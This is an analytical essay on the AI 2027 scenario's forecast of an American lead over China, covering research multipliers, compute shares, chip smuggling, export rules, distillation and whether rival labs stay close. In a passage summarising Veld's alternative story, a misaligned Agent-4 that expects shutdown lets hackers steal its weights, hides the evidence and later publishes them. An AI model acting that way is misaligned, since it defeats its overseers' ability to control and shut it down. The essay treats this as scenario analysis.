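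The slowdown ending has a more extreme example. In February 2028, OpenBrain's multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, and the story treats them as close. If going from a multiplier of 25 to 250 still takes the forecast's nineteen research-years, going from 150 to 200 takes about 2.4, or about five days at those speeds. OpenBrain's five-day lead would then be about as large in research-years as its two-month lead the previous August. The comparison is rough because Safer-3 is a different kind of AI from Agent-4 and may not improve along the same path.

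### When the lag itself grows

A lag grows when the follower takes longer over a stretch of research than the leader did. Suppose that in four weeks the follower covers ground that took the leader three. The calendar has moved on by four weeks, but the follower has moved only three weeks along the leader's old timetable, so it is now a week further behind. If it had covered ground that took the leader five weeks, it would have gained a week. In general:

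change in lag per month = 1 − (follower's speed now ÷ leader's speed when it was at the same level)

The gap in research-years grows whenever the leader is currently faster than the follower. In August 2027, DeepCent would need a speed of 10 to keep its lag in months steady, because that was OpenBrain's speed in June. To stop the gap in research-years from growing, it would need to match OpenBrain's August speed of 25. At a speed of 15, it would be catching up in months but falling behind in research-years. This can happen only because OpenBrain is accelerating.

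DeepCent's multiplier in August is exactly 10. The lag therefore stays at two months if both companies' human researchers would work equally fast without AI. But the multiplier doesn't account for differences in compute, and DeepCent has only half as many chips as OpenBrain.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule of thumb, a guess based on two informal polls, is that researchers at a leading company would work at 40% of their usual pace with a tenth of the compute. If each halving of compute has the same proportional effect, researchers with half the compute would work at 76% of their usual pace. DeepCent's true speed in August would then be about 7.6, and its lag would grow by about a quarter of a month every month.

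If the lag were exactly two months in August, it would be 2.2 months in September, just under 2.5 in October and 2.7 in November. These round to the two, two and three months in the story. If speed were proportional to compute, the lag would grow by half a month every month and reach three months in October, when it is still two in the story. The estimate of 76% therefore fits better, but not by enough to be conclusive. The story gives the lag only in whole months, one of the polls had six respondents, and OpenBrain had slightly fewer chips in June than in August.

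The formula also has to include anything the follower learns from the leader. When DeepCent steals Agent-2 in February, it gains months of OpenBrain's work almost at once. The multiplier doesn't include this gain, because DeepCent's own research is no faster. Once the last spy is gone, DeepCent has to make all its progress through its own research, and comparing 7.6 with 10 becomes a better guide to its lag.

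#### The puzzle of the half pace

The AI Futures Project says DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace in August "mainly due to the compute deficit", which is difficult to reconcile with the multipliers. DeepCent's multiplier is 10 and OpenBrain's is 25, which already puts DeepCent at 40% of OpenBrain's pace, and its shortage of chips lowers that to about 30%. On these figures, DeepCent's weaker AIs slow it by a factor of 2.5 and its smaller supply of chips by a factor of only 1.3, so compute is the smaller cause.

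AI 2027 may already include the shortage in DeepCent's multiplier, despite its own definition of the multiplier. In that case, 40% is close enough to half, and the lag would be steady for the moment. But DeepCent's AIs would have to be better than OpenBrain's were in June, since they would be achieving the same speed with fewer chips, and DeepCent would be a little less than two months behind. Alternatively, AI 2027 may mean that DeepCent's AIs are weaker because it has had too little compute to train and improve them. Compute would then be the main cause of the slower pace, even though most of its effect came through the models.

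The two readings differ on whether the lag is already growing in August. The second seems more natural, but the story doesn't give enough detail to decide between them.

### Why research-years are not equal steps in capability

Under Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, the capability gap between two companies depends on the ratio of their total research-years, not the difference between them. In August, OpenBrain has accumulated about 15 research-years and DeepCent about 12.5, so OpenBrain is ahead by a fifth. In November, OpenBrain has 34, more than twice DeepCent's 15. Its lead has grown about sevenfold in research-years but only about fourfold in doublings, which are the better measure of capability under this rule.

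The authors' original timelines forecast had a similar problem. Lifland told AXRP that they had treated an AI with a multiplier of 2 as if it made progress twice as fast as before. He said this was wrong because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so multipliers from different dates aren't comparable as measures of progress. The takeoff forecast avoids the mistake because it estimates separately how long humans would need for each step, and its estimates are longer for the later steps.

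These estimates therefore matter as much as the multipliers. If the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher takes only 2.3 research-years, the low end of the 80% range, OpenBrain would complete it in about two weeks, before a follower three months behind had begun. If it takes 380 research-years, OpenBrain would need about six years. (The forecast lists 56 years as the slow end of the calendar range for this step. That looks like a misprint for 5.6, because the forecast also has the milestone arriving by 2034 in the slow case.) A follower that started the step three months after OpenBrain would then be about six research-years behind, which is less than 2% of the step, so the two companies' AIs would be almost equally good.

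Other forecasters' figures imply a smaller gap. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked three professional forecasters from a group called FutureSearch about the same step. Their combined medians were 11.5 research-years and one calendar year. At the average speed these figures imply, a three-month lag is worth about three research-years, or a quarter of the step, whereas in the story three months are enough for the whole step.

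Research-years stop making sense as a unit at some point, because a superintelligent AI may discover things that human researchers would never have found. Its multiplier for those discoveries is infinite. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this and say they aren't sure how to handle it. They suggest reading a multiplier of a million as a kind of average over fields where AI is a thousand times faster than humans and fields where humans would have made no progress. The same caution applies to the gap of 87 research-years in December.

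### What happens near a ceiling

The multiplier cannot rise forever. Kokotajlo and Lifland have it reaching a million by 2035, but they put little effort into this figure and thought the story would be much the same if it stopped at 1,000. If both companies reach 1,000 and stay there, a three-month lag equals 250 research-years, and that gap grows only if the lag does. The capability gap may even shrink, because 250 research-years matter less as both companies' totals increase.

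Running out of possible improvements has a stronger effect, because even an enormous multiplier then brings the leader very little progress. The follower still has improvements left to find, so it closes the gap.

In the example of falling training costs, a leader with a multiplier of 100 reaches hard limits in 18 to 37 days. A follower two months behind hasn't yet begun this stretch when the leader finishes it. For a few weeks, the follower is behind by all the progress that was left to make. If it then covers the stretch at 76% of the leader's speed because it has half the chips, it takes 24 to 48 days and reaches the limits a little over two months after the leader. From then on their algorithms are equally good, although the leader may still have more compute. These limits cap the size of the algorithmic gap, which lasts roughly as long as the original lag.

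A ceiling can also be temporary. The AI Futures Project expects OpenBrain to reach the limits of Agent-4's basic design soon after September 2027. By November the company has continued to progress with Agent-5, built on a different design. If the new design had taken six months to find, DeepCent would have had time to reach the same limits and start searching too. The gap's growth in the scenario therefore depends on OpenBrain finding a new design before DeepCent reaches the limits of the old one.

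Researchers disagree widely about how far away the final limits are. GATE, an economic model of AI progress from the research group Epoch AI, assumes by default that algorithms can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today's. An earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson allows them to become a trillion times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland compared the two models and considered GATE's limit far too low. The cost of training a given AI could halve about 13 times before reaching GATE's limit and about 40 times before reaching Davidson's. If human researchers achieved one halving a year, GATE's limit would leave only about 13 research-years of improvements. That is less than the gap between OpenBrain and DeepCent in November, so OpenBrain would run out of improvements before its lead could reach the November level.

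## The authors' case that compute keeps China behind

DeepCent falls behind in late 2027 mostly because it has fewer chips than OpenBrain, so the authors' forecast of a lasting American lead depends largely on their forecast of who will have the chips. Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, given its talented researchers, strong companies and plentiful electricity. The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that "in the end, it all comes down to compute".

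### From a fivefold advantage to a twofold one

The project estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024, China 15% and everyone else 10%. The authors expected these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and US export controls, which began in 2022, had made compute about 60% more expensive for them. China therefore seemed to be adding roughly a sixth as much compute as the United States, close to the existing ratio of one to five.

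AI 2027 puts China only three to six months behind because a lab can use only the chips it controls, and America's are divided among many companies. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. In the scenario, China has 15% of the world's compute and gathers 10 percentage points of that into one project, while the leading American company grows to 15–20%, or one and a half to two times as much as the Chinese project.

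The authors consider this generous to China. They assume that the United States keeps enforcing its export controls badly, and that China pools almost all its compute by 2027 while America pools hardly any. If any of these assumptions fails, they write, the American lead widens. But 10 points out of 15 is only two-thirds of China's compute, and if China pooled all of it, it would match the bottom of the American range.

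The growth figures come from Dean's compute forecast. He expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow from the equivalent of 10 million H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by December 2027. Each year, chips would become 1.35 times as efficient and factories would make 1.65 times as many. The leading company's compute would grow fortyfold in the three years to December 2027, because its share of the stock would also quadruple. Dean estimated that China had 14% of the world's AI compute in late 2024. That included the 9% owned by China's four largest cloud companies and about half of the chips outside the US and China, since many of those were in Malaysia and Singapore, where he thought Chinese companies were probably renting them or smuggling them home.

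### Replies on chips, energy and talent

China could in principle make its own chips, but the authors didn't expect it to make enough by 2027. Huawei, its leading chip designer, had products almost as good as the H100, but it made them from wafers that TSMC produced in Taiwan. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC was well behind TSMC, whose process relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has built. If American enforcement stayed mediocre, the authors thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement that also covered equipment and components could delay this to the late 2030s.

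They accepted that China has a big advantage in energy but thought that the United States could find enough power for its chips. Dean projected that American AI datacentres would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2027, or 3.5% of the country's generating capacity. This may be too low. Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) imply about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent for OpenAI's datacentres at the end of 2025, whereas Dean had assumed 0.75 for that year. If his 2027 projection is too low by the same proportion, American AI would need a little over 5% of national capacity, which is still a small share.

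The reply on talent is less convincing. The authors doubt that China would pull ahead even if it eventually had two to four times as much research talent as America, partly because methods leak so quickly between companies that neither country can gain much of an advantage in algorithms. They also think the United States is probably ahead on algorithms already. Early reports put the cost of training DeepSeek's model at $6 million, but the authors cite a later analysis that put the real cost nearer $1.6 billion. They attribute the model's success to the many chips DeepSeek bought just before export controls took effect.

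The authors' main argument is that researchers need compute to test ideas. In the takeoff forecast, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best human, make progress only 25 times faster. The authors write that on this scale a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers". But a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if each doubling helps equally, twice the talent would make research about 38% faster, and four times the talent would make it about 90% faster. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule of thumb, twice the compute makes research 32% faster. On the authors' figures, twice the talent would therefore roughly cancel out OpenBrain's advantage in chips.

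The authors also point out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour. However, much of that compute trains models or serves customers, so the ratio doesn't show how much compute research needs. The argument works better for late 2027, when AIs have taken over from human researchers, than for the years before. Even before then, a surplus of Chinese science graduates would help DeepCent only if it hired them, and American companies recruit worldwide.

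The authors concede that China will be in a strong position on both chips and energy if AI progress is slower than they expect and AI takes over AI research only in the 2030s. Their case for an American lead therefore depends on their timeline, which they have moved both earlier and later since 2025. They thought that weak enforcement would leave America with a slight lead in 2027 that shrank to almost nothing by 2030, while strict enforcement could preserve a strong lead beyond 2035. They estimated that strict enforcement would cost a few hundred million dollars and wanted the government to rank it above national defence, although they would have preferred an agreement to stop racing.

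### China's share in later data

Later estimates of China's share of world compute are lower than the authors' 15%, but how much lower depends on what is measured. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) has the lowest figure. It estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies, and that their share had been falling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a second estimate, based mainly on customs records, in which about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. The compute forecast for *Europe 2031*, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, uses Epoch AI's ownership data but measures shares by electricity instead of computing power.

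| What the estimate counts | China's share | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned by Chinese companies, by computing power, end of 2025 | Just over 5% | Smuggled chips, computing rented abroad |
| The same, by power use | About 11.5% | The same, and the lower efficiency of Chinese chips |
| Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | About 10% | Computing rented abroad |
| Compute used by Chinese companies, late 2024 (Dean's forecast) | 14% | Nothing in principle, but it includes a guess about chips in Southeast Asia |

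The power figure is higher because Chinese chips need more than twice as much electricity for the same computing. It is useful for planning a grid, but the figure in H100 equivalents is a better guide to how much AI research a country can do. Even that figure may overstate China's capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak operations per second by those of an H100, which leaves out memory and software, where Huawei is also behind.

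Smuggling explains most of the difference between a Chinese share of 5% and one of 10%. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese companies legally owned a little over a million chips, out of about 20 million sold worldwide. Including the smuggled chips raises China's share to 8% or 9%, or to between 7% and 13% across the range for smuggling. Some of this trade can show up in customs records, because the importing country may record chips that the exporting country doesn't. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

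Rented computing adds a little more. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that was already true at the end of 2025, Chinese companies had access to about 10% of the world total. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher figure for smuggling. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, which at OpenAI's power use per chip would be about 1.3 million H100s. That is within Epoch AI's range but twice its central estimate.

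So China probably has about two-thirds of the share of world compute the authors estimated. Dean's forecast of the world total, 18 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, was more accurate.

#### How much one company uses

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the ownership data can't be used to compare OpenBrain with DeepCent. Epoch AI has separately estimated how much compute each lab uses, though more tentatively than in its usual work. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, or 10–15% of the world's operating compute. OpenAI's supply had been roughly quadrupling each year while the world total tripled. If its share kept growing by a third each year, it would reach 18–27% by the end of 2027, so the authors' figure of 15–20% for the leading American lab looks reasonable and may be low.

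By these estimates, OpenAI alone had at least as much compute as all of China. If China has 10% of the world total in 2027 and pools two-thirds of it, as in the essay, the American leader would have more than twice and perhaps three times as much compute as the Chinese pool, instead of one and a half to two times. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule, a follower with equally good AIs would then do research at 65–72% of the leader's pace, compared with 76–85% on the essay's figures. Later data therefore strengthens the authors' case slightly.

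### Huawei and the memory shortage

The authors' doubts about Chinese chips have held up well, but they wrote mostly about wafers and lithography, and the immediate bottleneck is memory. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?*, updated in September 2026, Epoch AI found that Huawei's production depends mainly on high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Chinese companies had stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before export controls tightened in December 2024, and Epoch AI expected the stockpile to run out in 2026.

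It estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are about seven times as powerful, so the total computing power of Huawei's would be less than 4% of Nvidia's. Only about 240,000 of the Huawei chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output of computing power could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied, it would reach about 11%.

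The gap is smaller in total memory bandwidth, which matters more for some of the work of running a model. On that measure, Huawei's output using Chinese memory would be about 3% of Nvidia's in 2028. Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, which partly makes up for its chips being weaker. But its software is immature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

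These estimates also suggest that the authors conceded too much to China about the 2030s, at least on chips. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory, Epoch AI calculated that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is nearly as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025, but only 12–18% of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. China might therefore have a substantial chip industry in the early 2030s, as the authors expected, and still be far from equal to the US.

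### Export rules in 2025 and 2026

The authors assumed that American controls would stay leaky, and for most of this period they did. In 2025 Washington tightened its controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and official exports paused. Sales later resumed, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said was in exchange for China restarting rare earth shipments, SemiAnalysis reported. On 8 December the administration announced that it would approve sales of the much stronger H200, the most powerful AI chip it had yet allowed into China, according to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

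This made less difference than it might have, because H200 shipments stalled in regulatory limbo while Beijing promoted Chinese hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion. Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had reached mainland China by November 2026. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so legal sales had brought in about a sixteenth as much compute as smuggling had through 2025, by Epoch AI's central estimate.

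Smugglers used many routes. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted Nvidia chips were probably reaching Chinese users through university purchases and intermediaries in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US scrutiny, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and at first couldn't find about 50,000 of the chips, but later said it had identified substantially all of them. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

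Megaspeed's known business was renting computing power to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from datacentres in Southeast Asia. This was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026).

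Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this overseas access entirely. The Business Times attributed the estimate to unnamed sources (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, November 2026). The estimate suggests that rented computing matters much more to some Chinese labs than its share of the national total implies, although halving the rate of releases wouldn't necessarily halve the rate of progress, since each release may be a bigger step. Moonshot may also have another source of computing that the rule doesn't cover. Chinese financing filings, which the company disputes, show it renting banned Nvidia servers inside China.

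The authors expected stricter enforcement to widen the American lead. The new rule may test this, though it is unclear how strictly Washington will apply it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, but considers a middle course more likely.

### Training compute and research compute

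Frontier models have needed much less training compute than the scenario supposed, which is a larger problem for the authors' case. Dean's forecast has OpenBrain train Agent-1 with 4 × 10^27 operations between July 2025 and February 2026, and Agent-2 with five times as many by March 2027. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used under 10^26 operations, including some that had advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that recent gains in capability have come mostly from algorithmic progress.

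Agent-1's total is at least 40 times what most of those models used. The gap at the frontier may be smaller, because the statement doesn't cover every model. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26 operations, and considered 3 × 10^26 for one of them. Even that would be about a thirteenth of Agent-1's total. Anthropic may also be unusual, since its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their figures, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

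A Chinese company with 100,000 H100s would have about 1% of the world's stock in March 2025, roughly the share that the authors gave DeepSeek. At the 40% efficiency that Dean assumes, it would need more than three years to train Agent-1, but about a month for a run of 10^26 operations. Chinese companies would have had to pool their chips to train a frontier model if it had needed as much compute as Agent-1, but a single company can train one with 10^26 operations if it knows how.

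Learning to train models efficiently also takes compute, because it requires experiments that aren't counted in a model's training total. This is why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that less than half of Anthropic's recent research speed-up is due to AI itself, after accounting for the extra compute its researchers received. He uses a model, originally from Ryan Greenblatt, in which a lab with half the research compute but equal labour works at 73% of the pace, close to the 76% given by Kokotajlo and Lifland's rule.

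This part of the authors' argument still holds, and their scenario already allowed for it. Dean projected that the share of OpenBrain's compute used for experiments would grow from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while the share used for training runs would fall from 40% to 20%. Kaplan's statement may even imply that the capability gap would grow faster than it does in the scenario. If algorithms account for three-quarters of ordinary progress, instead of the half that AI 2027 assumes, a tenfold speedup in algorithmic progress makes overall progress nearly eight times faster instead of about five.

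The statement undermines the idea that fewer chips are enough to keep China behind. Suppose two companies always have the same methods, which make training three times as efficient each year, and both companies' compute grows 2.25 times a year, as Dean forecast for the world. A company with half the leader's compute could then match any of the leader's models after about four and a half months, and one with a fifth of the compute could do so after about ten. If the methods instead made training thirty times as efficient each year, the company with half the compute would be only two months behind. Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lag caused by having less training compute, as long as the follower gets the methods.

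If China doesn't get American companies' methods, it has to repeat the research with fewer chips, and the lag grows, as it does in the story after DeepCent loses its last spy. The authors' case therefore depends on American companies keeping their methods secret. This seems to conflict with their reply about Chinese talent, where they argue that secrets leak too quickly for either country to get far ahead. The record so far suggests that many methods have leaked or been discovered independently. In August 2026 the authors still thought a lag of six months was about right, although China had less compute than they had assumed and had not pooled it.

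## The objection that rivals would stay close

If methods leak this easily, it is hard to see how one company could get far ahead of the rest. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised this objection in April 2025, the month AI 2027 came out. *Thoughts on AI 2027* gives Harms's own views, not the institute's, and they are mostly favourable. Harms agreed that AI might well kill or disempower everyone within six years. But Harms thought the scenario was "very wrong" to give one American company a lead of three months or more. Harms saw OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as "largely within spitting distance of each other" and expected them to stay that close.

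Harms attributed this to slipstream effects. A cyclist who rides close behind another has less wind to push against, and an AI company just behind the leader has less to work out for itself. Engineers who change employers take their knowledge with them, which non-disclosure agreements only partly prevent. Engineers also talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal some of what companies keep secret. OpenAI had once been the clear front-runner but had lost that position by the time Harms wrote.

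Secrecy could stop much of this, but Harms doubted that companies would keep it up. They need to release models to attract staff and investors, and employees and chief executives love to talk about their successes. Harms therefore expected OpenBrain's rivals to be training their own versions of Agent-2 in January 2027, less than two months behind, and expected no clear front-runner by August.

Harms made the bolder claim that, after about six months of centralised research, China might match or even lead the American companies by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for its lack of chips. Harms's reason was that Chinese researchers would be pooling their work while the American companies still didn't trust one another. Leaks alone couldn't put China ahead, because they can only bring a follower up to the leader's level.

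A member of the AI 2027 team replied under the post and partly agreed, saying that over the previous six months they had come to see the race as more "neck-and-neck" than the scenario suggested. They still thought a single leader was a reasonable guess. They argued that although OpenAI had faltered, regression to the mean would probably give some company a lead of a couple of months again within a few years. This argument depends on such a lead being normal and the close race of 2025 being temporary. The main evidence for that was OpenAI's early lead, which Lifland has since attributed to a head start.

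### Why the authors now expect a closer race

Lifland told AXRP that the team now thinks a close race is more likely than it did when it wrote the story. The idea of a single leader was left over from early 2024, and he thought the team could have seen the change coming. OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it started using much more compute before the others did. If the team had guessed that compute would not become very concentrated, he said, it should also have guessed that the race would be close.

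His explanation and Harms's have different implications for China. If leaks keep the field together, a company with few chips can stay close too, but if the cause is similar amounts of compute, the American companies should stay close to one another while China falls behind. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the frontier with far fewer chips, which suggests that leaks matter a good deal. But they also seem further from the frontier than the leading American companies are from one another, so compute probably matters as well.

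AI 2027 expects gaps to widen because the company with the best AI also gets the most help building the next one. This alone increases the capability gap but not the time lag, because a rival one month behind, with equal chips and equally good staff, gets the same help a month later.

In January 2027, OpenBrain's multiplier is 3, so a one-month lead equals about three months of human research. In the race ending, the multiplier rises from about 70 in October to 250 in November, averaging roughly 120 to 140 over that month. By November, a one-month lead therefore equals ten to twelve years of human research. Harms could be right that rivals would stay within a month or two, and AI 2027 could still be right that the leader's AI would become far better than theirs.

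The lag itself grows only if the leader has some further advantage, such as more chips. Lifland suggested that a company with better AIs could afford to buy chips from competitors with worse ones, because it would get more out of each chip. It might also attract better staff or use its AIs to lobby the government. If officials mostly used one company's AIs and did what its chief executive wanted, that company could probably crush its rivals even if their models were nearly as good. Lifland's intuition was that these advantages would grow as AI became very capable, but he was unsure how strong they would be.

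He also expected that in a close race the companies would distrust one another and race harder, but that power might be less concentrated because several of them could check each other. Their AIs might have more varied goals, with some aligned and others not.

The public would probably see new models sooner as well. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's internal AI is often at least a few months ahead of anything outsiders can use, and Lifland thought close competition would narrow that gap. Earlier releases would help China too, because every follower could start copying a company's best model sooner.

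### A story with three American contenders

Steven Veld, a research trainee who worked with the AI 2027 team, explored these effects in an alternative story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026). It keeps the original dates but gives OpenBrain two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, which are both one month behind at the start of 2027. DeepCent is more than six months behind until it steals Agent-2, as it does in the original.

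The rivals fall more than one month behind. When OpenBrain gives its AI a richer form of reasoning than written text, NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris tries it, finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch, and goes back to readable reasoning. Elaris loses so much efficiency that it falls further behind despite having more compute. By July and August OpenBrain is pulling away from both companies, and their chief executives are privately discussing a merger. In this scenario, neither similar compute nor a rival's ability to copy a breakthrough is enough to keep the race close.

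The lead then changes hands twice. OpenBrain's Agent-4 has goals of its own and expects to be shut down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the evidence. DeepCent's AI learns enough from the stolen copy to become nearly as capable. In late October the US president orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, which leaves China ahead in early November. The president has most of OpenBrain's compute sold to Elaris, which has absorbed NeuroMorph by then. Elaris's AI eventually overtakes the Chinese one.

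AI 2027 has no leak of this kind. Its Chinese hackers steal Agent-2 without the AI's help, and after August 2027 DeepCent can no longer rely on spies. A misaligned AI that works on its own company's security could make theft possible again just when the company thinks it has stopped it. Veld's Agent-4 later goes further and publishes its own weights, so that any government with enough chips can run it.

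The race to market also leads the American companies to release agents in May and June that can do a large part of software engineering, and a faulty update by NeuroMorph's agent kills four hospital patients. The public and the government are therefore quicker to act when evidence against Agent-4 leaks in October. Veld thought early releases probably reduce the danger by showing people what AI can do, while racing itself increases it. But racing adds little danger in this story, because OpenBrain was already using only 3% of its compute for alignment in AI 2027.

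Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found the political upheaval a bit too fast and the outcome a bit too optimistic. He and Lifland helped choose its events, so the story shows how they and Veld think a close race might go and isn't independent evidence that one will happen.

### Which leaks survive secrecy

A leading company can block some of the ways its rivals catch up by not releasing its best model. One is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The follower opens accounts with the leader's service, sends it a great many questions and tasks, and trains its own model to give similar answers. It never sees the leader's weights or training methods, but it can pick up some of the abilities that the leader developed through expensive research.

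In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of doing this to its Claude models without permission. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a June column, reported that according to Anthropic the companies had used thousands of accounts and exchanged millions of messages with Claude. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published that May, argued that Chinese labs had stayed close only through their talent, loopholes in the export controls, and distillation. It said the US and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they dealt with the loopholes and the distillation.

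Anthropic would gain from such policies, since it competes with the companies it accuses of copying its product. Its estimate also implies that two channels, chips and fake accounts, explain most of China's ability to keep up. Harms's slipstream includes several others, and a crackdown on these two would leave most of those open.

A follower can't distil a model until it has access to that model, so distillation involves a delay. If the leader keeps a model private for three months and the follower then needs two months to collect answers and train on them, distillation alone leaves the follower at least five months behind. If the leader never releases the model, as OpenBrain decides with Agent-2, the follower can only distil older ones. The same limit applies to Fugu Ultra, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that switches between publicly available models. Sakana says Fugu Ultra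 can reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos, but the system depends on other companies continuing to offer those models.

Open weights help a follower more than distillation does because they give it the whole model. Harms expected that anyone who wanted a model like Agent-1 could get one free from Meta or another company within a few months. But a company that wants to keep its lead won't publish its best weights, and by 2026 many of the strongest open models were Chinese. Those models help Chinese companies keep up with one another and also help foreign companies, but China can't use them to learn what an unreleased American model does. Anthropic thought Chinese labs were also starting to keep their best models proprietary.

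It is harder to stop employees from spreading what they know. An engineer who changes jobs can describe a method that the old employer never published, and sometimes a rival only needs to know that an approach worked. But rivals should learn less this way as AI takes over the research. By September 2027, OpenBrain's researchers can barely follow what Agent-4 is doing, so a departing employee could pass on the main ideas but few of the details needed to reproduce them.

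#### Spies and security

Secrecy hinders spying less than it hinders the other ways rivals could keep up, and spying becomes more worthwhile as companies publish less. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with an interview podcast, that security experts inside and outside the AI companies had told his team it was really hard to stop the Chinese government from spying on a company if it was trying hard. He thought the government probably was trying hard. He added that the companies weren't trying very hard to prevent it, partly because many of the necessary precautions would slow them down.

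A close race at home would make those precautions even less attractive. Spending a few weeks on better security might lose a company first place if its lead is one month, but not if its lead is six. The American companies might stay close to one another and leak more to China as a result.

The authors and Harms disagree about how long the spying would last. In the story, China loses its last spy at OpenBrain in August 2027, and DeepCent then falls further behind. Harms expected China to have several spies in every major Western lab as late as May 2027, and generally expected worse security than the authors did. If even one well-placed spy had stayed at OpenBrain through the autumn, DeepCent's lag might not have grown.

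#### Leaks limit months better than capability

Leaks can limit how far a follower falls behind. Suppose every important method reaches a follower three months after the leader first uses it, and the follower takes another two months to build it into a model. If the follower has enough chips, it will never be more than five months behind, however fast the leader moves.

The capability gap has no such ceiling, because the same five-month lag covers more research as the multiplier rises. To keep the gap from growing, leaks would have to speed up as much as the research does. AI could help a follower understand stolen notes and rewrite its code faster, but it can't do much to shorten the months an engineer takes to change jobs or a company waits before releasing a model. The slipstream argument is therefore a better objection to the claim that the lag would grow than to the claim that the capability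 gap would.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Comparisons made in 2025 and 2026 range from a six-month lag to almost no gap. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, based its estimate on public rankings. State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* describes where Chinese models stood on similar rankings in 2026 and reports the conclusion of the 2026 AI Index, Stanford University's yearly survey of the field.

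| Measure | What it compares | Result for Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Public Elo rankings, May 2025 | Relative ratings of released models | About 3 to 6 months behind |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, as cited in August 2026 | Results on many benchmarks, combined | About 4 months behind |
| Anthropic's summary, May 2026 | Outside estimates of model intelligence | At least several months behind |
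| Artificial Analysis leaderboard, June 2026 | Overall standing of released models | GLM-5.2 alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
| LMArena overall leaderboard, 2026 | Users' votes between pairs of answers | In the top five, but never holding first place |
| Stanford AI Index, 2026 | Model performance | Gap "effectively closed" |

The table mixes lags with capability gaps. To find a lag, an analyst takes the best Chinese score and looks up when an American model first reached it. To find a gap, the analyst compares the best American and Chinese scores on the same day. The gap can be almost zero even if the lag is several months.

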